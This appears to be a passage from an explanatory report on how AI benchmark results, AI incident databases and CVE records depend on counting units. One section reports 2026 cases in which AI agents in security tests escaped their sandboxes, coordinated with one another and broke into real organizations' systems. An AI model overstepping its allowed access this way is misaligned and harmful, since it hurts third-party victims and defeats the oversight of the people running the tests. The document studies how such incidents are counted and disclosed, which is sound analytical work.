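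- They renamed variables, rearranged expressions and inserted useless code.
- They added misleading comments.
- They added misleading print statements.
- They added plausible but wrong hints about the output.

Performance fell by an average of 14.1% relative to the original programs. This average doesn't show how many programs a model gets right in every version. Suppose a model solves 90% of the originals and, after a 14.1% relative drop, 77% of each set of rewrites. The share of programs it solves in all five versions could be anywhere from 77%, if it keeps failing on the same programs, to zero, if it fails on different ones each time.

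The average is the better guide for someone who will ask each question once, in whatever form it takes. The share of problems solved in every version better shows whether a model's success depends on the wording. It differs from the share solved in all of several repeated attempts, where the wording stays the same.

An all-or-nothing score tends to fall as a family gains versions, just as ProgramBench's strict score falls with more tests. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would solve every version in 64% of families of two but only 11% of families of ten. The same model can therefore look far less reliable on a benchmark with ten versions per problem than on one with two.

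Testers can correct for this by scoring the same number of versions everywhere. If a model solves $c$ of a problem's $n$ versions, the chance that $m$ versions picked at random are all among the solved ones is

$$\binom{c}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

A problem with eight of ten versions solved gets no credit under the all-ten rule, but gets 28/45, or 62%, when $m$ is two. Averaging this credit over all problems gives a score comparable in size to one from a benchmark with two versions of each problem, although one set of rewrites may still be harder than the other.

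PrimeVul's pairs aren't comparable with pairs of rewritten problems, even though both contain two items. All versions of a rewritten problem have the same correct answer, so a model that answers consistently tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. The two items in a PrimeVul pair have opposite correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both always gets one wrong and fails the pair.

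Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of the flawed functions and cleared 45% of the repaired ones, for an average accuracy of 58% per function. If those judgments had been independent, it would have got 32% of pairs right, but it got 18%. The drop from 58% to 32% comes from requiring two correct answers, and the further drop to 18% comes from its tendency to give both versions the same label.

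## AI incident trackers: news reports, incidents, variants and campaigns

News coverage also contains duplicates, because many outlets report on the same event. Anyone who counts harms from AI has to decide which articles describe the same event, and whether a fraud with thousands of victims is one event or thousands. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a headline number of 362 AI incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. These figures come from the AI Incident Database, where human editors decide what counts as one incident. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to decide this, recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026.

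### Reports, incidents and issues

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its editors keep separate records for sources, called incident reports, and events, called incident IDs. Each incident ID has a title, a date, a short description and all the reports about the event, from news articles to court filings.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system played a part. The editors don't check every allegation. A risk that hasn't yet caused harm, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model, counts as an "issue" rather than an incident. This distinction follows the CVE catalogue of software flaws, which treats a flaw separately from any harm it causes.

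A later lawsuit, recall, fine or apology only adds reports to the existing record, as further news articles do. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator investigates months later, the regulator's notice is added to the original record.

### Why the database introduced variants

By late 2022, the database had received at least nine reports about face-recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Its editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before recording an incident. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) asked what should happen if every misidentification became public. Each new incident takes an editor's time and leads to further investigation and classification, so a system that repeated the same mistake every day would soon overwhelm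 the editors.

Their solution was the variant, a separate incident that involves the same AI system as one already recorded and has similar causes and harms. The first misidentification would get an incident ID, and each later one would become a variant of it. They also proposed a numbering scheme in which AIID:100.3 would mean variant 3 of incident 100.

The editors expected many more such cases. The number of incidents had more than doubled in 2022, and McGregor and colleagues thought generative AI would soon make the curve "vertical". They also wanted to collect many examples of the same failure so developers could test new systems against them.

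A count of incident IDs leaves out variants. If the checkpoint system misidentified 500 people, the database could record one incident with 499 variants. Five hundred articles about a single misidentification would also produce one incident, but with 500 reports and no variants.

An event must meet all three conditions to count as a variant. If nobody knows which AI system was involved in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor prefer to give the events separate IDs and link them as related. Missing information can therefore raise the incident count. Victims of a deepfake scam often can't tell which tool made the video, so similar scams tend to get separate IDs, while repeated errors by a known product can become variants.

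### When a campaign is one incident

Atherton and McGregor's guide, which dates from October 2026, sets out what editors should do with a new source:

1. Search for existing records of the event.
2. If the source is mainly about an event already in the database, attach it there as a report.
3. If it describes a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms, consider making it a variant.
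4. If the people, system, mechanism, setting or harm are meaningfully different, create a new incident ID.
5. If there is no event that qualifies, classify the source as an issue or leave it out.

Campaigns are harder to count because they consist of many events that can each look like an incident. Editors may treat a campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and aim. They usually prefer separate incidents when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or methods, and when people are likely to search for those events separately.

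The guide also allows a campaign and one of its events to have separate IDs if the event has, for example, its own victim or official response. The same article can support both records. But Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every "post, image, transaction, or target in a campaign".

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by several of the editors, explains why they merge events. Journalists often describe a disinformation campaign as a whole and leave out the details that separate records would need. A Russian campaign in Latin America therefore has one ID, while a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own because that event received enough coverage. Another ID covers more than a dozen fatal crashes that led a US regulator to investigate Tesla's Autopilot.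 Reports on such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

The main reason to keep events separate is that merging them hides information. Atherton and McGregor let editors create a new incident instead of a variant if a merged record would obscure differences in actors, places or official responses. Paeth and colleagues describe the same problem in a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database gives the scandal one ID, although the harm to each family could also count as a separate incident.

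Incident IDs vary widely in how much they cover. Among the new records in Atherton (2026), *AI Incident Roundup*, one ID covers Discord's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 users, and another covers a scam network with 15,500 web domains. Fake videos and images from Kosovo, most of them political, have 15 separate IDs. Airport videos supporting the politician Albin Kurti have a different ID from those opposing him.

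Counting individual outputs would make the total meaningless for most purposes. TIME cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok at one point produced 6,700 sexualized images an hour. If each image were an incident, one hour at that rate would add more than 18 times Stanford's total for all of 2025.

### Which year an incident belongs to

Yearly totals also depend on how editors date an incident. Atherton and McGregor list the options in order of preference:

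1. The date of the harmful event.
2. The date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode.
3. The first event in a campaign or other series.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
5. The first public report of the harm.
6. The publication date of the main source.

Under the third rule, a campaign belongs entirely to the year it began, even if most victims were harmed later. The last three dates are fallbacks for when nobody can establish when the harm occurred. They normally come after the harm, so poorly documented events tend to be counted in later years than they should be.

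In 2026, the database's editors added the wrongful arrest of a Maryland woman after a face-recognition lead. The record is dated June 2021, so it raised the total for 2021 rather than 2026. By contrast, a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager is dated July 2026, although the guide's rules would move it to an earlier year if its start were known.

### One deepfake campaign under each rule

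Suppose a gang uses one face-swapping tool to make 300 fake investment videos, 100 in 2025 and 200 in 2026. The gang defrauds two people in 2025 and four in 2026. News outlets publish 40 articles, 5 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. One of the 2026 victims loses her home, and several outlets investigate her case.

| What counts as one | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each video | 100 | 200 | 300 |
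| Each article (incident report) | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Each victim, with a separate ID | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The first victim, with the other five as variants | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The campaign | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The campaign and the woman who lost her home | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The campaign and each victim | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The guide rules out an ID for each video, but an editor could defend any of the last five rows if the sources supported it. Separate IDs for each victim make sense if each fraud has its own good source. Editors can apply the variant rule only if they know that the same tool was involved. If the only source is a police statement about the gang as a whole, one ID for the campaign is the natural choice.

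The choice of unit changes the trend as well as the total. The incident count doubles from 2025 to 2026 if each victim gets an ID, but falls from one to zero if the whole campaign gets a single ID. The last row counts every fraud twice, once by itself and once as part of the campaign. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to link such records, so a researcher could remove the overlap, but a plain count of IDs includes it.

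### How many reports and incidents there are

By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached 1828. The number of active records may be somewhat lower, because when editors merge two records of the same incident, the retired number redirects to the surviving record.

The total number of reports is several times larger. In July 2026, the top three entries on the AI Incident Database's contributor list had 4,687 reports between them. One of the three, "Anonymous", combines an unknown number of people.

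Between late 2022 and 2024, the number of incidents roughly doubled, while the number of reports rose by about two thirds. In late 2022, there were about 2,000 reports on 300 to 400 incidents, or five to seven reports per incident. By 2024, according to Paeth and colleagues, there were more than 3,300 reports on more than 750 incidents, or about 4.4 per incident. One possible reason for the drop is that the newer incidents include more local stories that only one or two outlets covered.

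### What the AI Index counts

Stanford's 362 is the number of incidents dated to 2025, not the number of news reports published that year. Its chart starts in 2012, eight years before the database opened, so the years must refer to when the incidents happened, not when editors added them. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, introduces its figure of 233 for 2024 with the statement that "AI incident reports" are increasing. This wording can easily mislead, because the 233 are incidents in the database's terms, and the number of reports would be far higher.

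Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) republishes the series and warns that incidents are probably undercounted and that counts for past years may change. Between May and July 2026, after Stanford's report came out, the editors added at least 37 incidents dated 2025, which would raise that year's total from 362 to 399, or by 10%.

The 2024 figure is 233 in both editions of the AI Index, although the incident database's editors have kept adding incidents from that year, including at least 12 between February and July 2026. Stanford HAI may have carried over the old number. If so, the comparison is fairer than it looks, because both totals date from a few months after the end of the year they cover. Comparing a fully updated 2024 total with a still incomplete 2025 total would understate the growth.

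### More harm or more records?

The rise from 233 to 362 is 55%. The number of records for a year is the product of four factors:

$$\text{records} = \text{harmful events} \times \text{share reported} \times \text{share editors find} \times \text{records per event}$$

Even if the number of harmful events had not changed, a 16% rise in each of the other three factors would have produced almost exactly this increase, since 1.16³ is about 1.56. The evidence on each factor is incomplete, but it gives some idea of which explanations are plausible.

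More media coverage could explain part of the rise. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, which means total AI news has grown faster than the number of incidents in it. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because most AI news has nothing to do with harm. More articles about new products would lower the share even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

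Editing effort also affects the total. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, had contributed 902 new incidents by July 2026, more than half of all those in the database. In early 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed. A later search produced the group of 15 incidents from Kosovo. Six of them are dated 2025, so that search added 1.7% to Stanford's total for the year. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

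The editors have also been adding incidents faster, from about 18 a month between late 2022 and August 2024 to about 33 a month over the next year. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new IDs, and the next three three-month roundups, through July 2026, cover 108, 109 and 148. Editors added another 210 IDs between August and mid-November 2026. But faster editing is not separate evidence against an increase in harm, because editors also add more incidents when there are more to find.

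Changes in how editors separate incidents are a less likely explanation for most of the rise. They could account for all of it only if editors would previously have merged 129 of the 362 incidents, more than a third, with others. The rule that allows a campaign and one of its events to have separate IDs appeared in the guide in October 2026, long after Stanford's count, although the guide partly documents what editors were already doing. Giving a large campaign a single ID also lowers the count, so if more of the harm now comes from scams with thousands of victims and one ID, the number of people harmed could be rising faster than the number of incidents.

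There are two reasons to think harm has increased too. First, the kinds of incident have changed in a way that fits the spread of generative AI. Before 2023, according to TIME, self-driving vehicles, face recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Second, the OECD's monitor, which has no editor deciding where to search, also shows a sharp increase. More news coverage could still raise both totals, so the 55% is good evidence that publicly known incidents have increased but a poor estimate of how fast harm is growing.

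### How the OECD groups articles by machine

The OECD's monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then removes events that seem unrelated to harm from AI. A larger one classifies the rest as incidents, which caused actual harm, or hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an event's three articles are classified as hazards, the event becomes a hazard, even if the larger model had classified it as an incident.

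The next step looks for duplicates. The software converts the summary of each new event into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning. It compares two summaries $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they differ. For each new event, the software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor. It then uses another language model to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor records it as a new incident or hazard.

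The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event by mistake, so the search for similar events evidently misses some of them. If the 40 articles about the hypothetical deepfake campaign appeared in five bursts, several weeks apart, the monitor could record anything from one to five incidents. The model could also wrongly merge two unrelated gangs that use fake videos of the same celebrity, if the summaries of their cases are similar enough.

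The OECD has used its current method since November 2024 and has been reclassifying earlier events, which it first classified with older machine-learning techniques. Until it finishes, some of the difference between earlier and later years could come from the change of method.

### The OECD's totals

Stanford HAI reports that the OECD's monitor had a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. It doesn't give a total for 2025, but that average is equivalent to about 3,900 a year, almost 11 times the 362 in the AI Incident Database. The gap reflects both the OECD monitor's wider, multilingual news coverage and differences in how reports are grouped into incidents, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

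The total on the OECD's website is larger still, because it includes hazards and earlier years. It was about 18,935 when the newest item was from 10 November 2026. Some of these items would not be incidents in the other database. For example, the OECD's list includes a warning from China's minister of state security about threats from AI, dated 14 September. Atherton and McGregor would classify a general warning as an issue at most.

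The OECD's total can also fall. Its list showed about 17,629 when the newest item was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The drop of about 581 suggests that the OECD merged, reclassified or removed records, unless the two totals came from different search settings. The total then rose by about 34 a day until 10 November. One part of the OECD's methodology gives a similar average of 30 incidents and hazards a day, but another part gives about 10.

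### One fraud under both sets of rules

A recent case from Taiwan shows how the two methods can put the same harm in different years. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The gang began creating fake dating profiles in 2022.

The AI Incident Database has one ID for the whole scam, Incident 1824. Under its dating rules, the incident belongs to the year of the first known fraud, which could be as early as 2022. Reports of a later trial or conviction would go under the same ID.

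The OECD's monitor works from news as it appears, so it would normally record the same scam in September 2026, when the indictment is reported. Reports of a trial several months later would fall outside the four-day window and could count as a second incident. The scam could therefore add one incident to 2022 in one tracker and one each to 2026 and 2027 in the OECD's, regardless of how many victims it had.

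Adding totals from several trackers would create more duplicates. MIT's tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026), so the two cover largely the same incidents. The OECD's monitor collects its own articles, but both it and the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news, so they will often record the same events.

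Comparing shares is one way to avoid depending on totals. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the OECD's data into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Shares don't change if every theme grows at the same rate. But they always add up to 100%, so a surge in deepfake stories could lower the share of privacy stories even if the number of privacy stories also rose.

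### Comparing companies

Comparisons between companies are even more sensitive to the counting unit than comparisons between years. At least six of the new IDs from May to July 2026 concern Waymo's robotaxis. In separate incidents, the robotaxis allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injury, blocked an ambulance, drove onto light-rail tracks and entered a flooded road. Another ID covers several drives into closed construction zones in two states. The ID for the investigation into Tesla's Autopilot covers more than a dozen fatal crashes. Counting these seven IDs gives Waymo six incidents and Tesla one.

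Even with a consistent unit, incident counts wouldn't show which system was safer, because the companies' cars drive different distances in different conditions. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.

A company's count can also change without any new incident. Editors tag each incident with the companies that developed and deployed the AI system. If two spellings of a company's name have separate entries, merging them raises the remaining entry's count. One incident can also count toward several companies, so the companies' counts can add up to more than the number of incidents. For example, if a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model, an incident involving the chatbot adds one to each company's count.

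## The 2026 break-ins during AI security tests: agents, systems or incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their AI models had entered other organizations' systems during security tests. By the companies' own counts, OpenAI had the most agents involved and Anthropic declared the most incidents, so which company looks worst depends on the counting unit. Neither count shows whose models are more likely to break in, because that also depends on how many comparable tests each company ran.

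### What the four companies reported

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. They ran on two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

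On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two more incidents, which it counts separately. In one, a model entered a real website during a test by Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers. The other came from testing by UK AISI, which had identified 19 events that went beyond what its tests allowed. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI does not describe either as a break-in at another organization.

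Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in Irregular's tests. They involved six runs, and in four of these the agent attacked the same company. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs and four models, with one agent per run. These figures leave out what Claude Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's tests.

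Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives the number of runs as three, citing The Wall Street Journal. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached one company in an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

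A blank cell in the table means that there is no published figure.

| | Models | Agents taking part | Test runs | Organizations entered | Incidents declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 2 | about 700 | | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI, outside testers | at least 1 | | | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 7 | 7 | at least 3 | 4 |
| Google | at least 1 | | 3 | 3 | |
| Meta | 1 | | | 1 | 1 |

The count for the Hugging Face incident is one organization if only Hugging Face is considered a victim, and three if two customers of other services are included. OpenAI says its agents also used a customer's account at another online service, which it doesn't name, and entered software that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. It found no sign that the agents had compromised either service itself.

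Anthropic counts three organizations in its first three incidents but doesn't say how many the fourth involved. In one of the first three, code from the model ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic counts only the security company whose infrastructure the model went on to enter, not the owners of the other 14 systems.

### Which company looks worst

Anthropic has the most models and the most declared incidents, with four against OpenAI's three, but OpenAI has about a hundred times as many agents. Anthropic also has the most test runs among the published figures. If each OpenAI agent counted as a run, as each Anthropic agent does, OpenAI would have about 700 runs.

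The ranking by number of organizations depends on whether the two customers are counted. Without them, OpenAI has two (Hugging Face and the website in Irregular's test), Google has three and Anthropic has at least three. With them, OpenAI has four, and Anthropic could match or pass that, depending on its fourth incident. Meta doesn't rank worst on any count.

How UK AISI's tests are counted could also change the comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats everything Mythos 5 did in those tests as one incident, separate from Anthropic's own four because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Including it would raise Anthropic's total to five. If each of the 19 events were counted separately, Anthropic's total would rise from four to 21, but OpenAI's would rise only from three to four because it already includes the tests as one incident.

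Counting only misalignment incidents, meaning cases in which the model itself behaved badly, would give another number. Google doesn't consider its case misalignment. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that all three involved misalignment. This raised its count of misalignment incidents from zero to three without any new break-ins.

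The number of agents partly reflects how OpenAI organized its test. Many agents ran at the same time and found a way to exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. The 1,200 agents that communicated therefore didn't decide independently whether to join the attack. If the correlation between their decisions were only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as ten independent agents. In contrast, each of Anthropic's seven runs had a single agent working alone.

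### The missing denominator

A model's tendency to break into outside systems is a rate, so measuring it requires the number of comparable runs. Anthropic came closest to publishing such a count. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Its much wider September search covered about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review.

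| Counted as one | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run with a break-in (6) | 141,006 cybersecurity runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incident (3) | 141,006 cybersecurity runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Run with a break-in (7) | 9.2 million transcripts picked out by the first scan | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Run with a break-in (7) | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The first two rows leave out the fourth incident because it didn't occur in the 141,006 runs. Dividing all seven runs by 141,006 would mix a numerator from one search with a denominator from another.

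The best denominator for measuring a model's tendency to attack would include only runs in which the model had a working internet connection and a similar reason to look for a target outside the test. None of these denominators is limited to such runs. In one test, the model attacked the same company in four runs, but Anthropic hasn't said how many times it ran that test. The attack rate would be 40% if it ran the test ten times and 0.04% if it ran it 10,000 times.

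For OpenAI, METR gives only "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means 20,000 to 90,000, between 0.8% and 3.5% of them took part in the attack, roughly 180 to 820 times Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 runs. If the whole attack counts as one incident, OpenAI's rate is one incident per 20,000 to 90,000 agents, a range that includes Anthropic's incident rate of 1 in 47,000. Almost the entire gap therefore comes from counting agents instead of incidents. Both comparisons are rough because the two companies' figures cover different tests.

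Google and Meta haven't published their total number of runs. Google's three runs would give the same rate per run as Anthropic's if they came from about 70,500 comparable runs, and a rate ten times as high if they came from about 7,050. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations". That figure combines several developers' models, so it can't be used to compare them.

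Controlled tests give very different rates. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates are high partly because every run puts the model in a situation that invites the behavior, and Anthropic is cautious about how well they predict what models do on the real internet.

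The controlled tests also show how little a single run can reveal. In one of the July incidents, Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Of the eight models in another simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of attempts to get out of a closed test environment (70%), but it wasn't involved in any of the four incidents.

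### Companies that look harder find more

Each disclosure also led to the next. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic started reviewing its own tests and found its first three incidents within two days. It told Irregular about them on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about the website that one of OpenAI's models had entered. Without Anthropic's search, OpenAI might not have included that incident in its total.

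Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. The search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A company that stopped after the first search would have reported three incidents, and one that never searched could have reported none. Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the break-ins.

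Google's total was zero until 18 September, although its tests had taken place in May, so a comparison in August would have made it look like the safest of the four. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says the case became public through The Wall Street Journal.

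Irregular ran tests for all four companies, so it could have given a more complete count, but its August report gave no total, as The Record pointed out. Irregular wrote in the report that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google's confirmation came weeks later.

### How the two trackers recorded the break-ins

The AI Incident Database records the whole Hugging Face attack under one ID, *Incident 1604*. The entry had 12 reports attached, including one about the Modal customer. It lists OpenAI itself as a harmed party alongside Hugging Face.

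Anthropic's July announcement has three IDs, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), and the fourth incident has its own. The database therefore counts incidents as the companies declared them, rather than counting companies, victims or runs. Anthropic has several IDs, the Hugging Face ID covers several victims, and the four runs against one company share an ID. If Anthropic had described its three July cases as one failure in Irregular's tests, an editor could more easily have given them a single ID.

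Reports are even harder to add up. Incident 1629 has 16 reports, many of which cover all three July incidents. The editors linked one shortened version of Anthropic's September assessment to all four IDs, so summing their report counts would include it four times.

The OECD's monitor has at least eleven records of these and similar events, dated from 21 July to 1 September. Eight mention the Hugging Face attack, and six of those concern only OpenAI. Two of the six are dated 28 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026) counts Hugging Face and four other platforms, while *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (OECD, 2026) mentions only Hugging Face and a Modal Labs customer. The monitor's four-day limit for adding articles can't explain two records with the same date, so its search for similar events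 must have failed to match them.

Other records combine companies. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because their models all went beyond Irregular's tests. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), from the same day, adds the Chinese developer Moonshot and the Hugging Face attack. A third, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face* (2026), followed an investigation by the state of Alabama.

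| | AI Incident Database IDs | OECD records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 1 | 8 |
| Anthropic's three July incidents | 3 | 5 |

The OECD column counts every record that mentions the Hugging Face attack or names Anthropic, so a record that does both can appear in both rows. By this measure, Anthropic has three times as many entries as OpenAI in one tracker and fewer in the other. The OECD's records mostly follow bursts of news, so a company can gain another record when an executive gives an interview or a state opens an investigation.

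### One cause or several break-ins

Irregular argues that the disclosures about its tests should count as one incident. It had made up a company name for one test, and the name matched a real internet domain. Because the test had internet access, models from several developers targeted the real domain. Irregular therefore says that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents".

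A single record suits someone who wants to fix the test, because changing the name or disconnecting the internet would have prevented this group of break-ins, whichever model was involved. A single record also avoids counting the same victim several times. The four companies' figures for Irregular's tests add up to at least eight organizations. If one organization is on all four lists and there is no other overlap, those eight entries cover only five organizations.

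However, the shared name doesn't explain every case. Anthropic says its three July incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular wasn't involved in the Hugging Face attack or in a separate case with Moonshot's model Kimi, and cites a law firm's warning that treating different failures as one could lead organizations to fix the wrong things.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejects Irregular's argument even for cases that share a cause. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he told The Record. Break-ins at different organizations harm different people, and each victim needs to be told. The AI Incident Database's variant rule also suggests separate IDs when the models come from different companies, because a variant must involve the same AI system.

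Separate records with a link to the shared cause are more useful for a public database than one combined record. A reader can group them by cause, victim or company, and remove a victim that appears twice if its identity is known. A single record for Irregular's tests would allow this only if it listed every break-in, and Irregular hasn't published that list.

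## Firefox 150: bugs, CVE records and credits

In April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150, a new release of its browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Its official list of security fixes for the release had only 41 entries, three of which credited Anthropic. All three figures are correct. The 271 are bugs, the 41 are records in the public CVE catalogue, and the three are records for bugs that Anthropic had reported separately.

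### Who assigns CVE records

CVE Numbering Authorities assign identifiers, such as CVE-2026-6746, to publicly disclosed software flaws and publish the CVE records. Many are software makers that cover their own products, as Mozilla does for Firefox.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign an identifier to the authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the software's maker. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program decides whether the flaw is real and, if it is, has another authority assign the identifier. The company whose software has the flaws therefore usually decides how many records they get.

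### How many records a report gets

The current CVE rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Their main test is whether flaws are "independently fixable". An older version, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that flaws meet this test if a fix for one could leave the others unchanged, even if the maker doesn't fix them separately.

| Situation | Records |
|---|---|
| Two flaws that can be fixed independently | 2 |
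| Two flaws that may or may not be independently fixable | 1 |
| A flaw that occurs only when another one does | 1 |
| One flaw in two products that share the flawed code | 1 |
| The same flaw in two products with different code | 2 |
| The same flaw in two products that may or may not share code | 2 |

When an authority knows little about two similar crashes, it should publish one record if they are in the same program and two if they are in different programs. Uncertainty therefore lowers the count in the second row and raises it in the last.

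If a fix is incomplete, the CVE numbering authority may give the remaining problem a new identifier or keep using the old one. It may also merge or split records after publishing them, so the number of records can change even if nobody finds another flaw.

### Do the rules allow rollups?

Mozilla gives bugs reported by outsiders their own CVE records, but it normally groups bugs found by its own staff into rollups, which cover many bugs with one identifier. The CVE rules have no provision for this grouping. They recommend separate identifiers for flaws that can be fixed independently, and many of the bugs in a rollup probably qualify, since Mozilla tracks them under separate numbers in its bug database.

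However, this is a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement ("must"). The rules also leave the number of vulnerabilities and records to the authority's judgment, so they discourage rollups without clearly forbidding them. Version 4.2.0 came into force four months after Firefox 150, but its revision history lists no change to these provisions, so the same provisions probably applied in April.

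Rollups are convenient because one browser update fixes every bug in them. A company that needs to know whether its computers are up to date gains little from 154 separate records. Separate records would also take more work, because Mozilla would have to describe each bug and decide whether it is a vulnerability. In its rollup descriptions, Mozilla says only that some of the bugs showed signs of memory corruption and that it presumes attackers could have exploited some of them.

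However, a rollup doesn't identify any particular bug. The rules recommend including enough information to distinguish a flaw from similar ones, and "memory safety bugs" is too general a description to do that. If attackers started exploiting one of the 154 bugs, its CVE identifier would not distinguish it from the other 153.

A rollup also gets a single severity score. The record for Firefox 150's largest rollup, the CVE Program's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150* (2026), includes a score of 7.5 out of 10 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a score of 9.8 for a Firefox 148 rollup that links to only four bugs. Adding up or averaging the records' scores would therefore give those four bugs more weight than the 154 in the Firefox 150 rollup.

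### How 271, 41 and three fit together

The Firefox 150 advisory (Mozilla, 2026) originally listed three rollups and 38 records for individual bugs. The bug counts for the rollups come from Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published two weeks later. The table is based on the assumption that each individual record covers one bug.

| | Records | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
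| Individual records crediting Anthropic | 3 | 3 |
| Other individual records | 35 | 35 |
| Rollup CVE-2026-6784 | 1 | 154 |
| Rollup CVE-2026-6785 | 1 | 55 |
| Rollup CVE-2026-6786 | 1 | 107 |
| Total | 41 | 354 |

The rollups contain 316 bugs, including the 271 that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 45 through methods including manual inspection, other AI models and fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash.

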